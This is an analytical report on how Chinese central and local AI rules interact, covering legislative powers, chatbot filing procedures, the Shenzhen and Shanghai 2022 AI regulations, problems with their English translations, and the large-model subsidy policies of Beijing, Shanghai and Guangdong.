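# Tracking local and provincial Chinese AI policy alongside central regulation

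## How central and local AI rules fit together

China governs artificial intelligence (AI) at two levels. The national legislature, the State Council (the cabinet) and the ministries write rules that bind companies nationwide. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the central internet regulator, is the most active of these bodies on AI. Below the central government, 31 provincial-level governments and nearly 300 large cities apply many of the national rules and fund the industry. Some have also passed their own AI regulations since 2022.

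Outside researchers should read both the national and the local rules. The national rules set out what an AI company must do, but they give little idea of which office the company will deal with, how that office handles doubtful cases, or which city is paying for the company's computing power.

### The case for reading provincial documents

An early essay from Nesta, a British innovation foundation, challenged the common picture of China's AI programme as top-down and monolithic. By Nesta's figures, the provincial and local share of China's public spending on science and technology rose from 48 per cent in 2007–2011 to 59 per cent in 2015–2016. By the end of 2018, more than 20 provinces had also issued at least 30 policies to support AI. The essay warned against overstating the scale and success of this local activity, which seems right, since governments can publish plans without carrying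 them out.

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how provinces and cities built research parks and offered generous subsidies as they competed to become national AI hubs. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) disputes the view that central and local governments work top-down, and argues that both take a more collaborative approach.

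The most systematic evidence comes from Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh's *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China* (*Journal of Contemporary China*, 2024). They compared local policies with the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, the State Council's 2017 strategy for making China a world leader in AI by 2030. Between 2017 and May 2023, they counted more than 6,000 local policies that mention AI, over 500 of them with AI in the title. They traced the provincial policies that cite the national plan, and coded central and provincial texts for references to Xi Jinping, defence, national security and international competition. They also compared how quickly each province followed with a long-term plan, how many AI policies it issued and how many types of policy instrument it used.

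Central and provincial AI policies have different goals. Central documents tie AI to rivalry with other countries, security and defence as well as growth. Provincial documents are mostly about the local economy, though there are exceptions, such as Shaanxi, which aims to lead in defence applications. Provincial industry targets are, if anything, more ambitious than the centre's. Guangdong alone planned to host at least a third of the AI firms in the national target. Seven provincial-level governments, including Hebei, Hainan and Xinjiang, had no long-term AI plan at all. By the study's count, Shanghai had issued 31 policies and Xinjiang had issued one.

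The study's explanation of why some provinces move faster is less convincing. Khanal and colleagues link speed to political authority and a strong private sector combined with weaker universities, and they suspect that some quick provinces simply copied the central text. But Anhui, one of the four provinces on their fast path, took 623 days to produce a plan, longer than 17 of the 24 provinces with a recorded time. Beijing took 2,123 days, but that does not mean the capital neglects AI. The study's finding about priorities is more useful, although it comes from plans written before most of the local AI laws.

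### Who issues what, and whom it binds

Chinese AI documents have similar titles and very different force. The issuing body is a better guide than the title.

| Document | Issued by | Binding on |
|---|---|---|
| National law (法律) | National People's Congress or its standing committee | Everyone in the country |
| Administrative regulation (行政法规) | State Council | Everyone in the country |
| Ministry rule (部门规章) | CAC and other central departments | Everyone in the department's field, nationwide |
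| Local regulation (地方性法规) | People's congress of a province or city, or its standing committee | Everyone in that province or city |
| Special economic zone regulation (经济特区法规) | People's congress of the zone, or its standing committee | Everyone in the zone |
| Local government rule (地方政府规章) | Government of a province or city | Everyone there, but it cannot add duties without a basis in higher law |
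| Policy document (measures, opinions, action plans) | Any government or department, down to a city district | Officials under the issuer; companies only through the conditions on money they apply for |

Districts rank lowest and have no legislative power, but they do have budgets, so a district document is typically a list of subsidies with conditions attached. Technical standards are outside this ranking. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* treats them as a third layer of the national framework, beneath legislation and administrative measures. Most standards are formally voluntary, though a company that wants a regulator's approval has good reason to meet them.

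The word 办法 ("measures") is the term most likely to mislead readers, because it appears in the titles of both CAC rules that bind the whole country and municipal subsidy schemes that bind hardly anyone. Authorities normally issue binding rules under a numbered order (令) and policy documents under a notice (通知).

Chengdu chose to issue its measures on promoting the AI industry as a government rule rather than a local regulation. They took effect on 1 September 2026 as the country's first local government rule on AI, according to 刘 (2026), in *全国首个人工智能地方政府规章《成都市促进人工智能产业发展办法》正式实施*, a report for the Science and Technology Daily. A city official explained that a local regulation takes long to pass and is hard to amend, while the government can adjust a rule as the industry changes. The official also said that Article 93 of the Legislation Law allows the city to propose turning the rule into a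 local regulation after two years. The article is stricter than that, because a city that issues a rule as a stopgap must ask its congress to legislate if it wants to keep the rule's administrative measures beyond two years.

### What a province, a city and a special economic zone may legislate on

The Legislation Law, last amended in 2023, divides up the power to make local regulations.

A province may legislate to carry out national law, to deal with local affairs, and on matters that national law does not yet cover. The last power matters most for AI, because China has no comprehensive national AI law. Only the national legislature can make law on some subjects, including criminal punishment and the basic institutions of civil law, so a province could not write its own general law of liability for AI harm. The cities of Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing rank as provinces and have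 the same powers. A bill on promoting the AI industry reached the Jiangsu provincial legislature for its first reading in July 2026.

An ordinary city with districts can legislate on fewer subjects: urban and rural construction and management, environmental protection, historical and cultural heritage, and grassroots governance. The list does not name industrial policy, so a city has to fit an AI regulation under one of these headings, presumably management. The standing committee of the provincial congress must also approve the city's text. It reviews only whether the text is lawful, and has four months to approve one that conflicts with no higher law. 新浪科技's *破解产业痛点促进技术向善 人工智能地方立法多点开花加速探路* (2026), a survey of local AI legislation, reports that Suzhou and Guangzhou both passed AI regulations in 2026. Suzhou's took effect on 1 December, and 钛媒体's *江苏首部人工智能专项地方性法规在苏州出台* (2026) describes it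 as the first AI regulation from a prefecture-level city, the ordinary rank below a province.

Special economic zones have the most room to depart from central rules. Shenzhen, Xiamen, Zhuhai, Shantou and the island province of Hainan may adapt national laws and administrative regulations inside the zone, as long as they respect the constitution and the basic principles of the laws they adapt. The zone sends the result to the national legislature and the State Council for the record, explains what it changed, and doesn't need a province's approval. Shenzhen used this power for its 2022 AI regulation, and Xiamen's legislature took up its own AI bill in October 2026.

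If a local regulation conflicts with a national law or a State Council regulation, the national rule prevails, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress can annul the local one. If a local regulation filled a gap in national law, any parts that contradict a later national law lose their effect when that law takes effect.

The main AI rules, however, are ministry rules, including the CAC's. On paper, neither a ministry rule nor a local regulation automatically outranks the other. If they conflict, the State Council gives an opinion. If it favours the local regulation, that regulation applies; if it favours the ministry rule, the question goes to the national standing committee for a ruling.

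Under the Administrative Penalty Law, local legislators can also pass regulations that carry any administrative penalty except detention and the loss of a business licence. Rules issued by local governments can carry only warnings, public criticism and limited fines.

### The central rules in force in late 2026

The national framework consists of several general laws and a few narrower AI rules. Duan (2026), in *China AI Note*, lists most of them as binding law. A companion rule came later.

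- **Cybersecurity Law (2017).** Network operators must keep their systems secure, and an amendment in force since 1 January 2026 added an article on AI, as Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025) reports.
- **Data Security Law (2021).** Organisations that handle data must protect it according to its importance.
- **Personal Information Protection Law (2021).** Companies need consent or another legal basis to process personal information, including when they do so with AI.
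- **Recommendation algorithm provisions (March 2022).** Platforms must let users switch off personalised recommendations, and those able to sway public opinion must file their algorithms with the CAC.
- **Deep synthesis provisions (January 2023).** Providers of tools for synthetic images, voices and video must label the output and verify users' identities.
- **Interim Measures for generative AI services (August 2023).** Companies that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in China answer for their training data and for what the service produces.
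- **Labelling measures (September 2025).** AI-generated content must carry a visible or audible label where the public could mistake it, and a hidden one in the file's metadata.
- **Rule on AI companion services (2026).** Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or virtual family members, a ban that *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* locates in Article 14.

### One chatbot's way through filing

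Central and local rules meet most often in filing (备案). Suppose a company in Guangzhou has trained its own language model and wants to open a chatbot to the public. The Interim Measures apply because the public in mainland China will use it. *企业AI备案了吗？* (朱 and 吕, 2026), a guide from the law firm Jincheng Tongda, explains that a tool for the company's own staff would in principle fall outside the Measures.

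The company starts by assessing its own product. According to 朱 and 吕, the filing has to cover the model's origin, the training data, what the service can do, and the company's arrangements for safety, content control and risk. In practice, the company submits an application form and attaches the safety assessment, the user agreement, the instructions for data labellers, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. In a 2024 technical document that later became the basis of a national standard, the national cybersecurity standards committee asked for at least 10,000 keywords, at least 2,000 test questions, and acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of questions.

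The bundle goes to the provincial cyberspace office, here Guangdong's, for a first review. The office checks the papers, sends back incomplete ones and usually tests the model. It can delay an application but cannot grant the filing, because that decision belongs to the CAC, which reviews the case again and publishes the services that pass. Beijing's office runs its own telephone line for filing enquiries and applications, listed with its hours in 京报网's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

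Once the chatbot is live, the company must show the model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product page, according to the CAC's regular notice on filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (国家网信办, 2026).

Suppose a second company builds a homework helper that calls the first company's model through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. The app needs only registration (登记), which the local cyberspace office handles itself. Because the model has already been reviewed, the office mainly asks who runs the app, which model it calls, what it offers and who is responsible for the app's safety. A model's filing does not cover every product built on it, though many companies assume it does.

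Which of the two procedures applies is less clear when a company modifies a model. In 朱 and 吕's reading, an app usually still needs only registration if the company writes prompts or connects a document database. Hosting an unfiled open-source model on the company's own servers and offering it to the public probably requires a full filing. Substantial retraining may also require one, but no public rule sets a threshold. 朱 and 吕 suggest looking at whether the model's weights changed, whether its abilities changed, and who controls it and is responsible for its output. Without a fixed threshold, a company will normally get its first answer from its provincial office, and that answer won't appear in the national rules.

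The totals have grown quickly. The April figures below come from 朱 and 吕, the August ones from 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the October ones from the CAC notice.

| Running total in 2026 | Services filed with the CAC | Apps registered by local offices |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April | 868 | 530 |
| 31 August | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October | 1,245 | 955 |

In September and October, local offices registered 224 apps and the CAC completed 133 filings, so nearly two thirds of the new entries went through a local office without a decision from the centre.

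The filings cluster in a few places. Beijing had 325 by 28 October, about a quarter of the national total, and Guangdong had 266 by 24 November, according to 第一财经's *广东省新增36款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). The dates differ slightly, but together the two account for somewhat under half of all filed services. Provincial offices announce new batches between the CAC's two-monthly notices, so their announcements are the quicker source. *China's AI Landscape* analyses the registry entries and argues that private companies drive development and that local governments actively shape where it happens.

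Enforcement is harder to observe. In April 2026 the CAC launched a national campaign against abuses of AI applications and made missing filings and registrations a priority of its first phase. 朱 and 吕 report that the authorities acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents during that phase. That figure covers violations of every kind, so the number of companies that had merely failed to file is unclear. 朱 and 吕 describe one local case, in which a company added a question-and-answer function to its product through the API of a filed model and assumed that it had nothing more to do. During a special inspection, the local cyberspace office told it to complete the filing or registration procedure and correct the breach. 朱 and 吕 name neither the company nor the place, and mention no fine. This single anonymous case is thin evidence, but it suggests that local offices do look for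 unregistered apps, though not how severely they punish violations.

### How far the centre still decides

The binding AI safety duties still come from the centre, which is a strong but incomplete argument for readers with limited time to ignore the provinces. (The Chinese term for AI safety, 人工智能安全, covers both harm that AI systems cause and attacks on them.) The duties to file, to label and to control content are all national. Provincial offices apply them but cannot waive them, and model developers depend on the CAC's decisions. Local texts focus heavily on promoting AI. Most of the 36 articles in Chengdu's rule concern research, uses for AI, computing power, data, talent and funding, and governance is one theme among several.

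Whether an AI rule is binding does not depend simply on whether it is central or local. The AI article in the amended Cybersecurity Law is mainly a policy signal and creates no new binding obligations, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from the AI safety organisation Concordia AI. Local regulations are law, and can bind companies on points that national rules leave open. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state news agency Xinhua's magazine 瞭望, presents the current local AI laws as exploratory steps toward later safety rules.

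So the objection is strongest for readers who only want to know what a frontier developer must do before releasing a chatbot nationwide. It is much weaker for readers who want to know how officials treat the hundreds of products built on filed models, or what the next national rule might contain.

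## The Shenzhen and Shanghai AI regulations of 2022

Shenzhen and Shanghai passed China's first two local AI laws within a month of each other. The standing committee of Shenzhen's people's congress adopted its regulation on 30 August 2022, and it took effect on 1 November. Shanghai's standing committee adopted its own on 22 September, and it took effect on 1 October. Both laws mainly promote the AI industry. Governance takes up 10 of Shenzhen's 73 articles and 7 of Shanghai's 72.

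Shenzhen's and Shanghai's laws both have a claim to be China's first AI law. Shenzhen passed its law first, and the South China Morning Post's *Shenzhen aims to be China’s artificial intelligence hub* described it as the country's first local regulation dedicated to boosting AI. The city made a similar claim in an official explanation, which appears in English at the end of *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Shanghai's law took effect first and, because Shanghai ranks as a province, was also the first provincial AI regulation.

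The official explanation shows that Shenzhen acted partly on central instructions. In October 2020 the central Party and government offices issued a reform plan that required Shenzhen to take the lead in several new fields, including AI, self-driving vehicles and big data. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told 瞭望 that large models had not yet attracted public attention in 2022 and that the priority was to help the industry get established. Neither law mentions generative AI, though both forbid certain uses of deep synthesis.

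### Definitions and new bodies

Shenzhen's Article 2 defines AI as the simulation, extension or expansion of human intelligence by computers, or devices they control, through methods such as sensing the environment, acquiring knowledge and making deductions. Shanghai's Article 2 instead defines AI as a field, consisting of the theories, methods, technologies and application systems that do these things and use knowledge to get the best result. Article 71 adds a list of technologies from the 2017 national AI plan, including machine learning, computer vision and virtual reality. Both definitions are broad enough to cover today's chatbots.

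Shenzhen's explanation also notes that China had no common statistical standard for the AI industry, so each place counted its AI companies and their output differently. Article 9 therefore requires Shenzhen to draw up its own classification, and Article 38 of Shanghai's regulation requires the same of Shanghai. Totals for AI companies from different cities may still not be comparable.

Each law provides for an ethics committee, but Shenzhen's has more formal power. Under Article 65, it drafts ethics and safety norms, studies how data and algorithms affect employment and personal information, and assesses and supervises how companies apply the norms. The industry and information technology bureau handles the committee's daily work and is also responsible for developing the AI industry, so the committee is hardly independent.

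Under Article 66, Shanghai's committee of ethics experts writes guidelines, advises officials and assesses the potential risks of AI in areas such as health and public safety. It has no power to supervise companies. Article 7 of the Shanghai regulations provides for a separate advisory committee on AI strategy, with experts from universities, research institutes and companies.

### Data and computing power

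Shenzhen's government must build a platform for public data, with a catalogue and rules for sharing it (Article 31). Companies and individuals who work on AI must remove identifying details from personal data before supplying it to anyone else, unless another law provides otherwise (Article 33). The law requires much less on computing power. The government must plan the infrastructure, but Article 34 only encourages universities, companies and others to build computing facilities and share their capacity.

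Shanghai's Article 13 requires more of officials. The city's economy and informatization department must write procedures for supplying public computing power and ensure that small and medium-sized companies can get it on affordable terms. The department can also give out computing power as a reward. Article 32 lets officials prioritize key AI projects for energy quotas and electricity connections, and Article 40 directs them to promote chips built on self-developed technology in large computing projects.

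Shanghai must keep an updated list of the public data it opens and protect fair access for small companies and individual developers (Article 18). The law names health and self-driving as fields in which the city should open more data.

These are real duties, but a company would struggle to enforce them. Neither law sets an amount of computing power, a price or a deadline, so the support a company gets depends on later policy documents and budgets.

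### How the laws deal with risk

Both cities adopted graded supervision, with stricter duties for high-risk uses of AI and lighter ones for the rest. Article 66 of Shenzhen's regulation calls for assessment in advance and risk warnings for high-risk applications. Medium- and low-risk applications need disclosure in advance and tracking afterwards.

Article 65 of Shanghai's regulation puts high-risk products and services on a list and requires a compliance review of whether they are necessary, legitimate and controllable. Other products and services are subject to disclosure in advance and control afterwards. Under the regulation, the city should also explore sandbox regulation, where companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision before the full rules apply.

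Neither the Shenzhen nor the Shanghai regulation defines high risk, and both leave the details to measures that each city's government has to write separately. This is a weakness because, without those measures, a company can't tell from the law which tier its product belongs to, who does the assessment or what it has to disclose.

Shanghai's Article 65 also lets city departments list minor violations in the AI industry that will carry no administrative penalty, and respond to them with criticism, guidance or a warning talk. The national Administrative Penalty Law already rules out a penalty where a violation is minor, the offender corrects it promptly and it does no harm, so a local list mainly helps companies and inspectors agree on what counts as minor.

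Shenzhen's best-known concession to companies is Article 44, which deals with products that have got ahead of the standards. A company may test or pilot an AI product if all of the following hold:

- The product is low-risk.
- No national or local standard for it exists yet.
- It meets an advanced international standard or specification.
- It does not touch on national security, the public interest or people's physical safety.

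Software that checks circuit boards for faults could plausibly qualify, but a driverless taxi would not, because passengers could be hurt. The article does not name the office that decides whether a product is low-risk, limit the length of a trial or guarantee that a successful product may be sold. It also depends on the missing definition of risk. My guess is that the article matters most as a signal to officials not to block a harmless product just because nobody has written a standard for it.

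### From the 2021 draft to the final text

Shenzhen took 14 months to turn its draft AI regulations into law. According to China Briefing's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, policymakers submitted the draft on 28 June 2021, and it already covered product approvals, research, procurement and ethics. The standing committee published it on 14 July and took comments until 30 July, according to China Justice Observer's *Shenzhen to Issue China's First Local Regulations on Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

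Shenzhen changed its definition of AI between the draft and final versions of its regulation. China Justice Observer describes a draft definition based on theories, methods, technologies and applications, which is closer to the definition Shanghai later adopted than to Shenzhen's final wording.

The draft reportedly also offered medical AI a fast track to approval, but the final law does not. Article 46 encourages hospitals to accept each other's ethics reviews of clinical trials and allows companies to use inspection reports from accredited outside laboratories when they register a device. Both steps could save time before the regulator's decision, but neither changes the decision itself. Shanghai was similarly cautious. Its Article 45 offers companies guidance on registration and supports their entry into an existing national procedure for innovative devices. This caution seems sensible,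 since the national regulator approves the riskiest medical devices and a city can do little to speed up its decisions.

### Which clauses bind

The table sorts the main clauses by their force, with article numbers in brackets.

| | Shenzhen | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| **Binds companies** | Remove identifying details before sharing personal data (33); put ethics norms into staff rules and training (69); explain algorithms used in public decisions or in business that affects the public interest (71); review ethics and risks, and avoid listed harms (72) | Avoid listed harms (67); secure biometric services (68); set no discriminatory conditions when using AI to hire, promote or manage staff (69); provide alternatives to AI-based public services where older or disabled people and others need them (70) |
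| **Binds the government** | Open public data (31); publish lists of wanted AI uses (43); report each year on the AI plan (62); set up the ethics committee (65); write grading measures (66) | Set up the advisory committee (7); supply public computing power (13); list open data (18); publish lists of wanted AI uses (48); write risk procedures (65); set up the ethics committee (66) |
| **Encourages, permits or explores** | Shared computing facilities (34); trials of low-risk products (44); insurance for AI products (56) | A "negative list" of off-limits activities (9); outside testing of algorithms (16); insurance (36); sandboxes and the no-penalty list (65) |

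The verbs in the Chinese text make it fairly easy to tell which provisions are binding. 应当 (shall) and 不得 (must not) create duties, 可以 (may) gives permission, and 鼓励 (encourage), 支持 (support) and 探索 (explore) impose little obligation. English versions blur the difference because translators put "shall" before nearly every verb, including "encourage".

The two cities sometimes regulate the same subject differently. For example, Shenzhen requires providers to explain certain algorithms in terms the public can understand, while Shanghai only encourages them to do so (Article 16).

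Even the binding clauses carry few penalties. Shenzhen's Article 72 bans acts such as discriminating against users and charging people different prices according to their habits or ability to pay. It refers to the Civil Code and to existing laws on national security, personal information and consumer rights for penalties. It attaches no penalty to the duties to explain algorithms, train staff or review risks. Shanghai's list of bans is similar, with age and occupation among the forbidden grounds for discrimination, but its law has no penalty clause. Local legislators could have set fines but chose not to. The 2022 laws therefore added rather little to the penalties companies already faced under national law.

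### What happened afterwards

It is unclear whether either city has set up its ethics committee or issued the promised risk lists and grading measures. Anyone checking could search the two city governments' websites for 人工智能伦理委员会 (AI ethics committee, in Shenzhen), 人工智能伦理专家委员会 (the Shanghai equivalent) and 分级分类监管办法 (measures for graded supervision), or look in Shenzhen's annual reports under Article 62. Later bills have nevertheless borrowed the two cities' model of graded supervision.

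The evidence about Shenzhen's lists of AI uses is better. In these lists of "application scenarios" (应用场景), the city describes jobs for which it wants AI products and invites companies to propose solutions. In 2022, the Ministry of Science and Technology and five other central departments encouraged regular publication of such lists. Shenzhen's Article 43 made this a legal duty the same year.

The city's congress later carried out an enforcement inspection (执法检查), which checks how well officials apply a law. An official from the congress's planning and budget committee told 瞭望 that the inspectors had found that, to some extent, publishing scenarios got more attention than putting them into practice. The congress recommended developing scenarios better and using AI in more new ways to run the city. The official said the city took up this advice in its later policies on becoming an "AI pioneer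 city".

One of those policies is probably the 2025–2026 action plan that Shenzhen's industry bureau published on 3 March 2025. According to the trade news site Laoyaoba, the plan aimed for more than 3,000 AI companies and over ten unicorns by 2026, along with at least ten incubators. It also promised the most open environment for AI applications, but its numerical targets count companies and incubators and do not measure whether hospitals or city offices use the products on the lists.

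I give the inspectors' criticism some weight, because a legislature has little reason to invent shortcomings in its own flagship law. But the account comes from one official and includes no figures or inspection date, and the same official reported clear results from AI in government services, city management and the courts.

### Reading the laws in translation

Only the Chinese texts are law, and the English versions differ enough to matter. Shanghai's leniency clause is a good one to compare across the two main English versions of the city's regulations. The official version is the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The other is CSET's *Regulations for the Promotion of the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022), which the AGORA database also carries.

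| Version of Article 65 | Wording |
|---|---|
| Chinese original | 依法不予行政处罚清单 |
| CSET translation, as carried by AGORA | "a list of non-administrative penalties for minor violations" |
| Official English | "a list of imposing no administrative penalties on minor illegal acts" |

The Chinese phrase means a list of cases that receive no administrative penalty under the law. The official English translation is clumsy but accurate. The CSET wording suggests that officials will draw up a list of some other kind of penalty, which is close to the opposite. Someone who read only that version could miss the leniency.

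The official English version also has faults, such as translating 社会资本 in Article 33 as "private capital". CSET explains in a translator's note to the Shenzhen law that the term covers all funding from outside government budgets, including money from state-owned companies and banks. Readers could therefore mistake state investment for private investment.

CSET is generally the best place to start. It prints difficult Chinese terms beside the English, adds notes and links to an archived copy of the original. Its Shenzhen translation is dated 7 December 2022, about three months after the law passed, so it is no help with breaking news. Three of its renderings also need correcting against the Chinese text:

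- **Article 1.** The Chinese bases the law on the "basic principles" (基本原则) of national laws. CSET leaves out those words, which are the sign that Shenzhen was using its special power to adapt national law. Shanghai, which was using ordinary powers, has no such phrase.
- **Article 33.** CSET tells companies to "anonymize" personal data. The Chinese term, 去标识化, means de-identify, a weaker standard in Chinese privacy law because someone with additional information could still work out who the person is.
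- **Article 38.** CSET's list of bodies that must take the lead in using AI includes "enterprises". The Chinese refers to public enterprises and institutions, so private companies have no such duty.

DigiChina, a translation project that started at the think tank New America and later moved to Stanford University, is mainly useful for national documents and is not a dependable source for local regulations. CSET itself sends readers there for the 2017 national AI plan. It is unclear how regularly DigiChina still publishes, so it's worth checking the date of its newest translations before looking there for anything from 2026.

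AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, puts local Chinese texts in the same searchable collection as laws from other countries. Its *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on Promoting the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022) uses a different translation from CSET's, so readers can compare the two. AGORA's translation keeps the "basic principles" in Article 1 and correctly translates the reference to public enterprises in Article 38, but its grammar in Article 33 wrongly makes the organisations anonymous instead of the data.

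The summaries need to be read with more care than the full texts, because both are machine-written and AGORA marks them as awaiting an editor's review. The Shenzhen summary leaves out the trials of low-risk products and the ethics committee. It also describes the law as implementing tiered risk assessment, although the law leaves the detailed rules for later. The summary in AGORA's *Regulations for the Promotion of the Development of the AI Industry* (2022) omits Shanghai's high-risk list and its leniency towards minor violations. The omitted clauses are among those a researcher on AI governance would most want to find.

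AGORA's dates can also mislead. It lists Shenzhen's law as "proposed" on 5 September 2022 and "enacted" on 1 November. The law was actually published on the first date, more than a year after the draft appeared, and took effect on the second. Because AGORA lists Shanghai's law as enacted on 1 October, anyone sorting by enactment date would conclude that Shanghai legislated first.

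## Large-model policies in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong

Shenzhen and Shanghai passed their AI laws a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Large models (大模型), the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of data and can handle many kinds of task. In late April 2023 the Politburo, a body of 24 senior Communist Party leaders, called for more attention to general AI (通用人工智能) and to preventing its risks. By mid-November, Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong had each issued a policy on large models or general AI. These are policy documents, not laws, so they don't bind companies.

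The English titles of these policies can sound more ambitious than their contents. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, explains that 通用人工智能 can mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or general-purpose AI. Beijing's official English version of its 2023 measures uses "AGI", while CSET's translation of a later plan, *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote “AI+” (2024-2025)* (2024), calls the same measures a policy on "General Purpose" AI. CSET's wording fits better, since only one of the 21 items in the 2023 measures is about new routes to AGI and most of the rest concern computing power, data and uses for large models.

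### Beijing

Beijing moved first, announcing its measures on 30 May 2023 at the close of the Zhongguancun Forum, as China Daily's *Beijing to establish AI innovation hub by 2025* (2023) reports. According to the English text from the Beijing Municipal Government (2023), the city would pool computing power from cloud companies, build two public computing centres and run a platform to manage capacity across clouds. It would also collect Chinese training data and support the use of large models in medicine, finance and government services. The text gives no amounts of money.

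According to Heide, Beijing planned for its science and economic departments to arrange a "compute partnership" between Alibaba's cloud business and the Beijing Supercomputing Cloud Center, which would pool and subsidise computing capacity. Beijing's large-model teams would apparently get priority, and the city planned to draw on extra capacity from Tianjin and Hebei. The wider partnership had 39 members, including Alibaba and Baidu, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing enlists Chinese Big Tech firms Alibaba, Baidu to boost AI models*. The English text of the measures doesn't assign any task to a named department, so it is hard for an outsider to check who was responsible for what.

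On safety, Beijing planned open platforms for evaluating models (item 9), help for companies with security assessments and algorithm filing (item 19), and a public platform for research ethics, with training (item 21). Heide adds that the city wanted independent non-profit organisations to develop the evaluation benchmarks, and wanted more research on "intent alignment" (人类意图对齐), getting a model to do what people intend.

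The official English version does not mention alignment. Item 7, on training methods, is the most likely place for it. Alignment there would be a research topic the city supports, and developers could release a model without working on it.

Beijing has since issued two further plans. The first, the "AI+" plan of July 2024, came from the city's development and reform commission, economy and information technology bureau, and science commission. Its targets for the end of 2025 were three to five advanced foundation models, 100 good industry models and 1,000 successful uses, according to 王 (2026) in the newspaper 中国城市报. The current plan, dated 5 January 2026, has nine programmes of action. Its main target is a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan within two years.

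The AGORA database is unreliable on the status of the *Measures for Promoting Innovation and Development of Artificial General Intelligence in Beijing* (2023). It lists them as proposed and "not yet enacted", even though the city's 2024 plan sets out to implement them.

Beijing's districts and development zones are better sources for funding amounts. In February 2025, Zhongguancun Science City, the technology hub in the city's north-west, published draft measures for comment that would provide up to 300 million yuan a year in computing subsidies. A large-model company using Chinese computing power could recover up to half its computing costs, normally capped at 20 million yuan a year. The draft would also support shared platforms for model evaluation and for safety and ethics.

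### Shanghai

Shanghai's industry, planning, science and finance departments and the Party's cyberspace office issued the city's measures on 20 October 2023. 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023‑2025年）* (2023) has 11 items and assigns none of them to a particular department. Companies that rented computing power through the city's scheduling system to develop large models could get back up to 10 per cent of the rent. Officials would set the share according to the size of the computing cluster and the results.

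Shanghai was more specific than Beijing about testing. It planned a national-level centre to test large models for performance, safety, ethics and compatibility with hardware and software. Developers did not have to use the centre, but the city supported state-owned companies and public institutions in giving preference to tested models. This could be a strong incentive for developers, because public bodies are large customers. The measures also offered companies help with safety assessment and algorithm filing, but had no provision on alignment.

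In December 2024 the city government's general office followed with a plan for using AI across Shanghai's economy. It aimed for more than 100 EFLOPS of AI computing power by the end of 2025. (One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second.)

The city's main subsidy policy now is 上海市经济信息化委's *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施* (2025), from 28 July 2025, which provides 1 billion yuan of vouchers:

- **Computing, 600 million yuan.** The city pays up to 30 per cent of the rent for AI computing power. Together with a district it can pay up to all of it, for one year at most.
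- **Models, 300 million yuan.** Companies that build applications on somebody else's model get up to half the contract price, to a limit of 5 million yuan.
- **Training data, 100 million yuan.** Companies that buy data from an unrelated supplier get up to 30 per cent of the price, also to a limit of 5 million yuan.

In 2023 Shanghai mainly paid companies to build large models, and now it also pays them to use other companies' models. Safety governance of frontier AI shares a smaller budget line with areas such as testing and pilot production. The city will cover up to half the investment in service platforms for these areas, to a maximum of 20 million yuan.

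Shanghai has many developers to support. By the end of 2025, 137 large models from the city had completed filing, according to the Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality (上海市科学技术委员会). China Daily's *Key policies give Shanghai AI advantage* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of the city's registered large-model companies are in Xuhui District.

### Guangdong

Guangdong's provincial government published its policy on 13 November 2023. 鉅亨網, a Taiwanese financial news site, reports that it contains 22 measures, with Guangzhou and Shenzhen as the "main engines" of the industry. The province aimed by 2025 to have more AI computing power than any other province, over 2,000 AI companies and a core AI industry worth more than 300 billion yuan.

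Guangdong's most distinctive idea was a "data special zone" for the Greater Bay Area, which includes Hong Kong and Macao. According to Xinhua's *广东探索打造大湾区数据特区* (2023), the province would use cooperation zones such as Hengqin and Qianhai to work out rules for moving data around the region. Xinhua groups the province's 22 measures under computing power, algorithms, data, industry and the business environment, with no separate heading for safety.

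A draft for comment from Guangzhou's science and technology bureau (广州市科技局), *广州市促进人工智能产业链高质量发展行动方案（2024—2026年）*, shows more clearly who does the work. It cites the provincial policy as one of its bases and names the responsible departments after almost every task. The industry and information technology bureau would give out computing vouchers worth up to 100 million yuan a year, with a limit of 3 million yuan per company, enough for 33 companies to receive the full amount. The justice and science bureaus would handle AI supervision, including ways to prevent risks to data security, research ethics and employment. The draft gives much less detail on how they should do this than on who qualifies for a voucher.

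Guangdong appears to have met its 2023 industry targets. According to Shenzhen Government Online, at the end of 2025 the province had more than 2,000 core AI companies and an industry worth over 300 billion yuan, up more than 40 per cent in a year. These figures call for some caution because they match the target thresholds exactly and come from the governments that set them.

Guangdong's computing target is harder to judge. Its 2024 measures, as translated by CSET, set a goal of 40 EFLOPS for 2025 and 60 for 2027. Shanghai's goal for 2025 was more than twice as high, even though Guangdong aims to lead the country. The two governments may measure computing power differently, since a chip's rated speed depends on the precision of the calculation.

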